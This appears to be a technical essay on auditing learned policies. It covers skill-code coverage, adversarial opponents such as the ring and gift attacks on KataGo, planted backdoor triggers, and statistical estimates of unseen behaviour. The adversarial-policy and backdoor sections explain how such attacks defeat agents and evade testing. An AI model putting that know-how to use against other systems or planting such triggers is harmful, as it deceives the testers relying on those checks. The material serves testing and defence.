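Suppose an agent has 50 skills and is tested in 100 environments, each with one start state and one random key, in episodes of 200 steps. If the skill never changes during an episode, there are 50 × 100 = 5,000 test cases. If it changes once, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 ordered pairs of skills, which gives 245,000 combinations of skill pair and environment. The total number of test cases then depends on how many of the 200 steps allow a switch.

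| Schedules allowed | Test cases | Time at one second per test |
|---|---|---|
| No switch | 5,000 | 83 minutes |
| At most one switch, always at step 100 | 250,000 | 2.9 days |
| At most one switch, at a multiple of 25 steps | 1,720,000 | 20 days |
| At most one switch, after any step | 48,760,000 | 1.5 years |
| Any skill in each block of 25 steps | 3.9 × 10¹⁵ | 124 million years |

A second start state for each environment would double the number of cases in every row. An audit that ran every skill in every environment would cover 100% of the cases without a switch, 2% of those with at most one switch at step 100, and about 0.01% of those where the switch can come at any time.

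Pairwise coverage reduces the work to 5,000 tests, the same number as the audit without switches. In the first environment, the auditor switches from each skill to the next one on the list, in the second to the one two places later, and so on, wrapping round at the end of the list. The pattern repeats after 49 environments. The tests include every ordered pair of skills, and every skill appears both before and after the switch in every environment. However, each pair appears in only two or three of the 100 environments, and always with the switch at the same step.

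This counting is impossible for behavioural foundation models, because the code z can take any value in a continuous space. To imitate a motion, BFM-Zero computes a new code at each step from the next stretch of the motion, so even a short clip uses a long sequence of codes.

### Sampling the codes

The simplest approach is to draw skill codes from the prior p(z), the distribution used in training. If there are only 50 codes, the auditor should run all of them instead, since 48 random draws would include only about 31 different skills.

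Random draws work well for METRA's Ant, whose codes are directions in a plane. With 48 draws, neighbouring directions are 7.5 degrees apart on average. Random draws work much less well with long codes. If z is a direction in 100 dimensions, a random draw has about a one in 20 million chance of falling within 60 degrees of any particular code, compared with one in three in a plane. Codes that are far apart may still produce similar behaviour, but the auditor can't assume that they do.

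The prior can also be a poor guide to which codes need testing. Eysenbach and colleagues compared DIAYN with an earlier method, VIC, which adjusts p(z) during training. They measured the effective number of skills as e raised to the power H(Z), which is 50 when 50 skills are equally likely. This number fell by a factor of ten when the prior was learned. The rarely sampled codes were still valid inputs, but the policy had little training on them. An auditor who sampled from the learned prior would seldom test the codes that are perhaps most likely to cause misbehavior.

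The operational distribution of a behavioural foundation model depends on what users ask for, so the auditor should sample prompts too. Meta Motivo's training drew codes from a mixture of recorded motions, states the agent had visited and uniformly random directions, and there is no reason to expect users' requests to follow the same mixture.

Recording the code as well as the prompt is also important, because the same prompt can return different policies. BFM-Zero computes the code, z, for a reward function from a random sample of stored states. Li and colleagues repeated this calculation for two reward functions. The results for one were fairly consistent, but a few runs for the other did very badly. An auditor who ran the second prompt only once would probably have missed those failures. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* adds that the usual calculation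 can represent high rewards inaccurately and so retrieve a suboptimal policy. A poor result may therefore come from how the system chose the code, even if the policy has a better skill available.

### Searching for rare behaviour

Random sampling is a slow way to find a behaviour that only a few codes produce, so the auditor can search the codes as a fuzzer searches start states. Li and colleagues showed that such a search can work, though they used it to improve behaviour. They attached a 4 kg weight to the robot's torso and asked it to stand on one leg. With the original code, it lost its balance and hit something within five seconds. They then used the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly tries many codes around a starting point and moves the search towards the ones that score best. The code it found kept the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds, without any change to the network.

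An auditor could run the same search with the score reversed, looking for codes that make the robot fall or hit something. Li and colleagues also searched over whole sequences of codes, which reduced the tracking error on a leap by about 29%. A similar search could look for dangerous switches between codes. But a search might find a harmful code that no prompt would return. Such a code matters a great deal if users or other software can set z directly, and less if they can only supply prompts.

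The auditor can cluster the trajectories, as in the studies of failure diversity, to see how many distinct behaviours the codes produce. A count of codes can overstate this number. Tirinzoni and colleagues note that models of this type can collapse to a few policies when the training data cover too little, so a thousand codes may produce only a handful of behaviours.

Clustering the codes instead requires no simulation, but a small change in the input can turn a pass into a failure, as it did in the four-neuron policy. This can happen even though similar motions have similar codes in BFM-Zero, and a code halfway between two others produced an intermediate movement in the examples shown. The same code can also produce different behavior in different environments. Li and colleagues found that their average results changed by less than 7% in a second simulator, but an average can hide a code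 that became much worse.

### Testing again after fine-tuning

An audit's results may no longer hold after the agent is adapted, depending on what changed. Eysenbach and colleagues adapted DIAYN by taking the skill that did best on a task and training the network further on that task's reward. All the skills share that network, so training one can alter the other 49. The auditor should rerun the earlier tests with the same start states and random keys, and compare the trajectories as well as the passes and failures.

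BFM-Zero's search for a better code doesn't change the network, so earlier test results remain valid for the codes and conditions tested. The new code still needs its own tests. Similarly, a controller that chooses among frozen skills doesn't change any individual skill, but it may use them in sequences that the audit never included.

### Tests for unsafe skills

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have systematically searched the codes of a finished agent of this kind for unsafe behaviour. Recent safety work mostly tries to stop the agent from learning unsafe skills.

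*Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) comes closest to measuring coverage of an agent's skills. It uses human preferences to steer training, then samples 1,000 skills and plots their trajectories in simulated rooms, including one with hazards to avoid. It reports that in most environments the skills agree with human values whatever the random seed. This checks the training method, and the plots show typical skills better than rare ones. If one skill in a thousand were dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no dangerous skills 37% of the time. The study also found that reversing the sign of one training setting, an error that could occur during configuration, could produce skills contrary to human values.

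*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) samples skills and records a safety cost at every step. The study collects this log to build a dataset for training other agents, but an auditor would want the same kind of log.

*From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* (2025) describes a method for learning skills on real robots, where a fall can damage the hardware. The user defines a set of safe states and a cost that is above zero only outside it. Training tries to keep the expected total of future costs at or below zero for every skill, with later costs counting for less. If safe states can have negative costs, a skill can satisfy this constraint and still enter an unsafe state. For example, a long run of safe steps at −0.1 each could offset one earlier unsafe step at a cost of 1. To catch this, an auditor would have to check every state in the trajectory against the safe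 set.

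## Which behaviours can high coverage miss?

A random sample of 1,000 skills can miss a dangerous one, but a coverage report could list that skill as untested. Other failures are harder to notice because they occur in situations that the report counts as covered or doesn't list.

### One harmless visit to a cell

On the MountainCar grid, a cell counts as covered after a single visit. Suppose the policy pushes the wrong way in one corner that takes up 2% of a cell. A visit to a random point in the cell would miss that corner 98% of the time. Fifty such visits would all miss it 36% of the time, and the tester would need 149 visits for a 95% chance of hitting it. Real visits are less useful than random ones because episodes from similar starts tend to cross a cell along similar paths.

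A finer grid would help, but the tester doesn't know how fine to make it. For example, KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, badly misjudges some positions in which a group of its own stones forms a closed ring. In Go, a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) compares one of these positions with the same position changed by a single stone, which breaks the ring. The network's activity was fairly similar for both positions in its 25th layer but clearly different in a few parts of the 26th.

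Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, so any grid with few enough cells to count would almost certainly put these two positions in the same cell. A tester who had tried only the harmless position would then record the dangerous one as covered.

### The same position with a different past

Most versions of Go have a "superko" rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position. Two games can therefore reach the same arrangement of stones with different legal moves. The earlier positions are formally part of the state, but a tester who records only the board leaves them out.

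Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained an opponent that exploits this rule. It sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back. Superko makes the recapture illegal, so a group that KataGo had effectively captured survives. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network playing with a modest amount of search.

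In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, one of KataGo's developers said that the local arrangement of stones used in the attack appears fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes it harmless. A tester who counted arrangements without the order of moves would therefore see this one pass many times. The developer also found that the network's predictions in positions with this arrangement didn't change with the version of the superko rule.

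### Opponents that behave strangely

If a policy shares its environment with another agent, the test case has to specify that agent too:

x = (start state, random key, other agent's policy)

Testers tend to use opponents that play sensibly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) instead trained opponents, called adversarial policies, to beat one particular policy, the victim. Because the victim stayed fixed, they could treat it as part of the opponent's environment and use ordinary reinforcement learning to search for ways to beat it.

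The victims were simulated robots that had learned by playing against earlier versions of their opponents for at least 680 million steps, while the adversaries trained for only 20 million. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check that the adversary's pose was responsible, the researchers also tested a "blindfolded" runner, which received a fixed, typical starting position instead of the adversary's real position.

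| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blindfolded runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trained blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | about 1% |

Strangeness alone didn't beat the runner. Blockers that moved at random or didn't move at all won less than 1% of games, so a tester who added a few odd opponents could easily have concluded that the runner was robust. (In a penalty shootout, the same simple opponents won 30% to 50%.)

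The researchers also measured how unusual the victim's neuron activity was. The adversaries produced the most unusual activity, but random opponents came close. Random opponents would therefore have scored nearly as high as the adversaries on a coverage criterion that rewards unusual activity, even in games where they almost never won.

The attack didn't work everywhere. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, one adversary won by kneeling in the centre, and its victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Adversaries trained against two other victims won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries did even worse with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suggest that victims are more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of the values they observe, but they compared only two kinds of body, which differ in many other ways.

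### Beating a superhuman Go program

Weak play doesn't explain why KataGo lost to the attack by Wang and colleagues, though it might explain why the robots lost. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the amount of search per move is measured in visits. The researchers estimate that at 4,096 visits it was already much stronger than the best human players.

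The first adversary tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games. The researchers then added a rule that prevented early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But when they repeated the training against that version, the new adversary exploited a different weakness. It lures KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring.

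This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the capture. A tester therefore couldn't rely on this estimate to detect the danger.

The adversary loses to human amateurs at Go, but its strategy is simple enough for people to copy. A Go expert on the research team studied how it played and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, which is an enormous advantage.

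Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Self-play didn't fix it either, although KataGo's public training run has produced more than 106 million training games since November 2020. The developer commented that rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them well.

An agent can have an excellent average win rate despite a weakness of this kind. Suppose a ring decides one ordinary game in 100,000, and KataGo loses every such game. This lowers its average win rate by only 0.001 percentage points, which no normal evaluation would detect. The average weights each weakness by how often it comes up in ordinary play, but an opponent who knows about the ring can make it come up in nearly every game.

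### Attempts at defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting a small share of self-play games from positions with rings. The new networks learned to beat the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it started winning again.

Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences. The first was the developers' own defence, with more training. The second alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer.

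| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Ring positions, May 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
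| Nine rounds of training | Last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make KataGo harder to beat. The separately trained adversary's win rate fell from 81% to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. *Beyond the Board* reports that the new ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 network dropped from 65% to 27% at 65,536 visits. Finding attacks also came to require more computing. In the nine-round experiment, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training the defence.

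In that experiment, the final network usually beat each of the nine adversaries it had trained against, so a test suite made up of those nine would have covered every attack known from training and found few failures. Two new adversaries then beat it often, using variations on the ring that a human would find no harder to defend against than the original.

Simulated robots showed the same pattern. After Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner, the original blocker's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%, but new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. The new adversaries won by tripping the runner, which suggests that retraining had made it somewhat harder to confuse. In games with several parties, *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that simply retraining the victims protected them poorly.

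A policy that survives one adversary may still be vulnerable to others. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defences against 432 attackers that tamper with what the agent observes and differ only in their training settings. The strongest 5% against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another, so a tester has to tune the attack to each policy.

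It isn't clear how vulnerable KataGo is today. In August 2026 its developers began moving self-play to transformer networks, which are stronger than the earlier ones. The result for the vision transformer gives little reason to expect this change alone to remove the weakness, but no published attack on the new networks has been found.

KataGo remains very strong in ordinary play. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a two-stone head start, and said he couldn't be confident of doing so consistently. The expert who used the ring attack had given KataGo a nine-stone head start. The two results involve different versions of the program, but they show that strength in ordinary play is a poor guide to worst-case performance.

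### Conditions the test environment can't produce

Some failures occur only under conditions that the tester's simulator or software doesn't allow. KataGo's developers warn that its default networks play "extremely poorly and nonsensically" on boards well above 25 × 25, in the April 2025 entry of the release notes collected under *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026). Boards that large require a separate build of the program, so a tester with the standard build could cover every item on a list and never see this behaviour.

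KataGo's developers know about this limit and provide another network for large boards. A limit that nobody has noticed is more worrying. If a delivery robot's simulator has no glass doors, no test will show how the robot reacts to one, and the coverage domain probably won't include glass doors either.

### Planted triggers

High coverage can miss a backdoor, a fault that someone plants by tampering with training. The policy behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a pattern in the agent's observations or a sequence of actions by another agent. Tests can visit every cell of a state grid without including the trigger, especially if the grid doesn't record the feature that contains it.

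The published detection methods look for signs of a backdoor instead of measuring coverage. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) uses reinforcement learning to search for opponent actions that trigger the backdoor in competitive games. It reports that the method succeeds across various agents and environments but is sensitive to attackers who adapt to it. It also argues that adapting would make the backdoor weaker and easier to notice.

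In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024) studied backdoor triggers that blend into the normal scenery of the Atari game Breakout. Existing methods for cleaning up a policy struggled with these triggers, but the network's neuron activity was distinct whenever one was present. They therefore proposed a detector that learns normal activity and flags departures from it. The detector could help while the policy is in use, but it can't warn a tester about a trigger that never appears in the tests.

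*BehaviorGuard* (2026) reports that backdoors tend to shift a policy's choice of actions even when no trigger is present. If this holds generally, ordinary test logs could contain evidence of a backdoor. The study does not cover attackers who deliberately hide this shift, leaving them to future work.

### The odds of meeting a rare trigger

If a trigger appears in a random episode with probability p, and episodes are independent, then

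chance of seeing it at least once in n episodes = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to the 444,764 tests from the earlier example of a state grid with 15 variables.

| Trigger appears in | Chance of seeing it in 444,764 episodes | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 episode in 100,000 | 98.8% | 300,000 |
| 1 episode in 1 million | 36% | 3 million |
| 1 episode in 10 million | 4.3% | 30 million |

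At one second per episode, 444,764 tests take about five days and 30 million take almost a year. A test that includes the trigger reveals the failure only if the oracle classifies the resulting behaviour as one.

A combination of common conditions can have odds of one in ten million. Suppose a trigger consists of seven independent conditions, each present in a tenth of episodes. In 444,764 tests, every pair of these conditions will occur together about 4,400 times, so pairwise coverage will be complete, but all seven will probably never occur together. If the policy is then deployed and runs a million episodes a day, the full combination will occur about once every ten days.

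*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) argues that ordinary testing is so inefficient at finding rare, catastrophic failures that it can create a false sense of safety. It proposes adversarial testing, which actively searches for failures.

### When a search has something to follow

A directed search can improve on these odds if the tester can see partial progress towards a failure. Suppose a test has seven settings with ten possible values each, and the policy fails on only one of the ten million combinations. If each correct setting lowers the policy's reward a little, the tester can adjust one setting at a time and find the failure in at most 64 tests. If the reward stays the same until all seven are correct, the tester has to keep trying combinations and will need about five million tests on average.

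Wang and colleagues had to create a signal of this kind for KataGo, because a new adversary loses almost every game against the full program and so learns very little from wins and losses. They started with an early, weak version of KataGo that used no search, then moved on to stronger versions and then to more search as the adversary began to win. KataGo's training method also helped by letting the adversary's network learn something about Go from lost games.

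Other methods search directly for situations where the policy does badly. MADRID, from the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), uses quality-diversity search to find such situations for policies that interact with other agents, without training an adversary. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) searches for sequences of opponent actions that lower a policy's reward, and counts a sequence as a trigger if the reward falls far enough. It can start the search from any point in an episode, so it doesn't depend on the right situation arising by chance.

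These methods work best when an almost correct sequence already does some damage. A backdoor that stays completely inactive until the whole trigger appears gives them little guidance. MDPFuzz had the same problem on Cart Pole, where every passing test earned the same reward. To find such a backdoor, the tester needs another clue, such as the shift in actions that *BehaviorGuard* checks for, or knowledge of who could have tampered with the training.

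## How much behaviour remains unseen after testing?

The test log gives a tester evidence about how common the unseen behaviours are, even though the tester can't list them. Suppose a policy runs for 10,000 episodes, and the tester's behaviour descriptors place those episodes in 300 cells. If every cell contains dozens of episodes, the next episode will probably land in one of those 300. But if most of the cells contain a single episode, the policy almost certainly has behaviours that the tests haven't shown.

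### The chance that the next episode is new

I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a problem of this kind while trying to break the German Enigma ciphers, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts, and Good published the solution in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next episode shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁ ÷ n

where f₁ is the number of behaviours seen exactly once and n is the number of episodes.

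This estimate works because the next episode the tester runs is in almost the same position as the last episode of a shuffled log. If the 10,000 episodes are shuffled, the last one shows a behaviour missing from the other 9,999 only if that behaviour occurs once in the whole log. If 40 behaviours occur exactly once, 40 episodes meet this condition, and each episode is equally likely to be last, so the chance is 40 ÷ 10,000, or 0.4%. The next episode has one more predecessor, which makes it slightly less likely to show a new behaviour, so the estimate is very slightly too high on average.

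The total probability of all unseen behaviours is called the missing mass. If the log contains 40 behaviours seen exactly once and 20 seen exactly twice, a standard approximation puts the typical error of the estimate at √(40 + 2 × 20) ÷ 10,000, or about 0.09 percentage points. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error can reach about 0.61 ÷ n for the least favourable distribution, where n is the number of episodes. With 10,000 episodes, that is a typical error of about 0.8 points, twice the estimate of 0.4 points.

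*On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can be guaranteed to come within, say, 10% of the true missing mass for every distribution. Good-Turing achieves this accuracy when there is a long tail of rare behaviours. It fails when the probabilities fall off geometrically, for example when each behaviour is half as likely as the one before.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a behaviour. If one cell holds every episode, f₁ and the estimate are both zero, and if each episode has its own cell, the estimate is 100%. A figure of 0.4% therefore means little without the descriptors and cell sizes, and the tester should set both before looking at the log.

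### How many behaviours are missing

A second estimate, Chao1, concerns the number of unseen behaviours instead of their probability. It also uses f₂, the number of behaviours seen exactly twice:

unseen behaviours ≥ (n − 1)/n × f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

The example gives 40² ÷ (2 × 20) = 40 unseen behaviours. Adding the 300 in the log brings the total to at least about 340, so the tests have covered at most about 88% of the policy's behaviours. Chao1 thus offers a way to estimate the total number of behaviours, the denominator that state and descriptor coverage lack.

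Suppose all the rare behaviours are equally likely, and each should appear λ times on average in a campaign of this length. The numbers of behaviours seen zero times, once (f₁) and twice (f₂) are then in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2, so f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) equals the number never seen. In practice, some behaviours are much rarer than others, and more remain unseen than the formula gives. Chao1 is therefore a lower bound, though random variation in f₁ and f₂ can still push it above the true number.

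No comparable upper bound exists. A missing mass of 0.4% could consist of 40 behaviours that each occur once in 10,000 episodes, or of four million that each occur once in a billion. According to *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), this is why Anne Chao, who devised the estimator, thought it unreasonable to give a single figure for the total.

### Results from software fuzzing

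Ecologists use these formulas to estimate how many species live in a forest from a sample of insects. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied them to fuzzing by treating each test input as an insect and each path through the program as a species. One example is a week-long run of the fuzzer AFL on an image library. The Chao1 totals for 12 and 24 hours can be calculated from the published counts.

| | 12 hours | 24 hours | One week |
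|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million | 973 million |
| Paths found | 4,944 | about 5,100 | 5,392 |
| Paths seen once, twice | 447, 70 | 95, 42 | not given |
| Good-Turing estimate | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million | not given |
| Chao1 estimate of all paths | 6,371 | about 5,200 | 5,408 |

After 12 hours, the estimated total was nearly a thousand paths higher than the estimate at the end of the week. The 24-hour estimate was too low, since the fuzzer later found almost 200 more paths than that. At 24 hours, the tool reported that it had found about 98% of the paths, but the true figure was at most 95%.

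Böhme also predicted how many of the program's statements AFL would cover later in the run. Most predictions were within a percentage point. But after ten minutes, when coverage was 70.5%, the formula predicted 71.7% for the 15-minute mark, and actual coverage was 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL adapting its inputs to what it has already found. Across six programs, the estimates had reasonably low bias and improved as the fuzzer ran more inputs.

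Good-Turing needs a correction when one test can exercise several items. Suppose a MountainCar episode takes an unusual route through 30 grid cells that no other episode enters. This adds 30 to f₁, although only one episode did anything new. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an illustration in which the "probability" reaches 10.21. Their solution is to count the runs that contain at least one item seen only once:

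chance that the next run shows something new ≈ (runs with at least one such item) ÷ n

The new estimate of the chance that another input would cover something new was tested on eight programs, with the fuzzer's coverage guidance switched off. The true value came from running the same number of inputs again and counting how many covered something new. On the database program SQLite, the average error was 8.5 times the true value for the ordinary estimate and 0.14 times for the new one. A tester who wanted to stop once the chance of new coverage fell to one in a thousand should have stopped after 6.4 minutes. Using the new estimate, they would have stopped after 7.2 minutes, and using the ordinary one, after almost six hours. On the image library libpng, where few items appeared together, the two estimates were about equally inaccurate.

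For policies, the ordinary formula therefore suits behaviour descriptors, since each episode has only one, but state coverage requires the corrected version.

### Estimates of the total are less reliable

The evidence is weaker for estimates of reachable coverage, the most that a given fuzzer could ever cover. Liyanage and colleagues tested seven estimators, including Chao1's counterpart for tests that exercise several items. On five small programs where they could find the true total, the early estimates were much too low, but six of the seven estimators later came within 15% on average.

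On six real programs, the fuzzer AFL++ kept finding more code after it had passed the estimated maximum. The table shows the number of basic blocks, which are short stretches of code without branches, averaged over 30 runs.

| Program | Covered after one day | The seven estimates of the total that day | Covered after one week |
|---|---|---|---|
| ffmpeg | 15,296 | 15,362 to 17,237 | 22,555 |
| freetype2 | 6,294 | 6,439 to 7,068 | 7,204 |
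| gif2png | 486 | 486 | 506 |
| jasper | 3,959 | 4,004 to 4,517 | 4,584 |
| jsoncpp | 1,113 | 1,113 | 1,124 |
| readelf | 2,716 | 2,782 to 3,105 | 3,056 |

For five of the six programs, even the highest estimate was below what the fuzzer covered by the end of the week. With gif2png and jsoncpp, the estimates implied nothing was left to find. Policy tests could look finished in the same way if every episode ended at the same obstacle, such as a door that the robot rarely opens. Very early estimates could also be far too high, as when one estimator predicted 11,213 blocks after 15 minutes on jasper.

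The fuzzer's adaptive search doesn't fully explain these errors. Liyanage and colleagues also simulated campaigns by drawing inputs at random according to the frequencies in their own logs, so the search was not adaptive and the true total was known. Estimates of the total were still poor until the simulated campaign was within about a factor of ten of finding everything. After that, they were accurate to within 3%.

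A better-fitting statistical model doesn't seem to improve estimates of reachable coverage. In *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) fitted six types of distribution to data from seven programs. They found that the best-fitting type gave no better estimates than existing methods, and they describe the problem as still open.

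*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to check an estimate without knowing the true total. Fuzzing studies often group inputs by time, for example into 15-minute blocks, and count the blocks in which each item appears. Changing the length of the blocks shouldn't change the estimated total much, so a large change suggests that the estimate is unreliable. The paper is a study plan, published before any results. A policy tester could run a similar check by grouping episodes into batches of 10, then of 100, and comparing the estimates.

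No published study seems to have used Good-Turing or Chao1 on the test log of a learned policy. The mathematics allows it, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) stresses that the species framework isn't tied to any programming language, environment or way of generating tests. The main practical difference is that policy testing produces much less data. AFL ran 125 million inputs in a day, while the policy-testing experiments described earlier often ran 5,000 tests per method. With so few episodes, a policy could have many behaviours that are each too rare to have appeared.

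### Ten thousand episodes without a failure

A tester who has seen no failures can also put a limit on the failure rate directly. If the policy fails in a share p of episodes, the chance of n episodes without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10,000 clean episodes, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, or 300 failures per million episodes. Lowering that limit to one per million would require three million clean episodes, which would take about five weeks at one second each.

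The 95% confidence level means that a policy that fails more often than the limit would fail at least once in at least 95% of such campaigns. It is not the probability that this particular policy's failure rate is below the limit, because that probability also depends on how good such policies tend to be.

If one of the 10,000 episodes fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 470 in a million. A team that then repairs the policy can't remove the failure from the log and keep the other 9,999 episodes, because those episodes tested a different policy. Choosing the best of several policies causes a similar problem. If a team tests 20 candidates that each fail in 3 of every 10,000 episodes, each has a 5% chance of completing 10,000 episodes without a failure, so there is a 64% chance that at least one will do so and look better than it is. The team should test the chosen policy again on new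 episodes.

Good-Turing also gives an upper bound on the chance of a failure. Böhme counts a path that crashes the program as a different species from the same path without a crash. If nothing has failed yet, any failure would be a new species, so the chance of a failure can't exceed the chance of finding a new species. Böhme uses this to bound the residual risk, which in fuzzing is the chance that the next generated input exposes a bug.

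In the policy example, this limit is 0.4%, more than ten times the 0.03% from the rule of three, because most new behaviours aren't failures. On four programs with known bugs, Lee and Böhme found that their corrected estimate was still about 40 to 350 times the true chance of finding a new bug, and the ordinary estimate was up to about 3,600 times the true chance. For random episodes that an oracle has judged, the rule of three is the better way to bound the failure rate.

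Good-Turing is more useful when the oracle may be incomplete, because the rule of three doesn't account for failures that the oracle doesn't recognise. Suppose an engineer watches a recording from each of the 300 cells and finds nothing wrong. The estimated chance that the next episode shows a kind of behaviour the engineer has never looked at is then 0.4%.

### Episodes that aren't a random sample

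Both estimates require the episodes to be independent draws from the distribution of interest, which is the operational distribution for claims about use. Repeating tests breaks independence. If a tester runs 1,000 test cases ten times each with the same random keys, a deterministic policy repeats itself exactly. Every behaviour then appears at least ten times, so f₁ is zero and the Good-Turing estimate of the unseen probability is also zero. The rule of three would give a bound of 0.03%, although 1,000 distinct test cases justify only 0.3%.

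Independent episodes can still come from the wrong distribution. Suppose 1% of a driving policy's tests take place at night, but 30% of its real journeys do. Ten thousand failure-free episodes would include only 100 at night, so the tests couldn't rule out a 3% failure rate on night journeys. Failures at that rate would affect about 0.9% of all journeys, 30 times the limit that the tester calculated. Neither estimate covers an opponent who chooses situations deliberately, because those situations don't come from a fixed distribution.

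Coverage-guided testing violates the assumption of a fixed distribution, because each episode depends on the ones before. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this effect adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, their study of coverage-guided (greybox) fuzzing. As the search moves towards unexplored code, its chance of hitting a particular error rises. Estimates that assume a fixed distribution then substantially understate the risk, because they average in the earlier part of the campaign, when that chance was lower. An engineer who stops when the estimate looks acceptable may have needed to run the campaign orders of magnitude longer.

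The risk here is the chance that the fuzzer's next input causes a failure, which can be higher or lower than the chance of a failure in use. Guided tests concentrate on difficult situations, so they will often fail more than ordinary episodes do, as MDPFuzz's tests did on BipedalWalker. But a guided search may also include too few tests of a common situation in which the policy fails. A guided campaign that finds no failures therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use, however many episodes it runs.

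### Correcting the bias

Researchers have proposed several corrections for guided fuzzing. One, the Reset estimator, counts only the items seen once since the fuzzer last added a new starting input to its collection. In Lee and Böhme's tests on eight programs, its estimates were too low by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The formula, as they write it, divides this count by the number of inputs in the whole campaign, which may account for part of the error.

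The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate log for each starting input that the fuzzer alters. It applies Good-Turing to each log, then averages the results, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each starting input. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* similarly makes a separate estimate for each source that a searcher can choose from. Mean Local's estimates were about 70 times too high on average, or 33 times with Lee and Böhme's correction for items that appear together. They attribute some of this error to new starting inputs, which get a high default value until the fuzzer has tried them. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate when deciding when to stop, but one this large would keep a team testing long after it had reached its target.

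Another proposal is to wait until f₁ falls to f₂, on the theory that guidance has little effect after that. If all behaviours are equally likely, f₁ is then an upper limit on the number still unseen. In Böhme's example, AFL hadn't reached this point after 24 hours, when 95 paths had appeared once and 42 twice. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) plan to test the idea by comparing guided and unguided fuzzers at that point. They note that the bias might not fall steadily and could even rise again during a campaign.

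### Keeping a random sample aside

A simpler option is to use guided search to find failures and a separate random sample to estimate the failure rate. With 10,000 episodes, for example, a tester could use 8,000 for the search and draw the other 2,000 at random from the operational distribution. If all 2,000 pass, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.15% on the failure rate. This is five times the limit from 10,000 random episodes without a failure, but the guided episodes could not have supported any limit.

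The random sample also shows how much the guided search missed. If 30 of the 2,000 random episodes show a behaviour absent from the guided log, about 1.5% of episodes in use would show a behaviour the search didn't find, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1.0% to 2.1%. This estimate doesn't need Good-Turing or any assumption about how the search chose its tests. Lee and Böhme got their true values in much the same way, by running extra inputs and counting the ones that covered something new.

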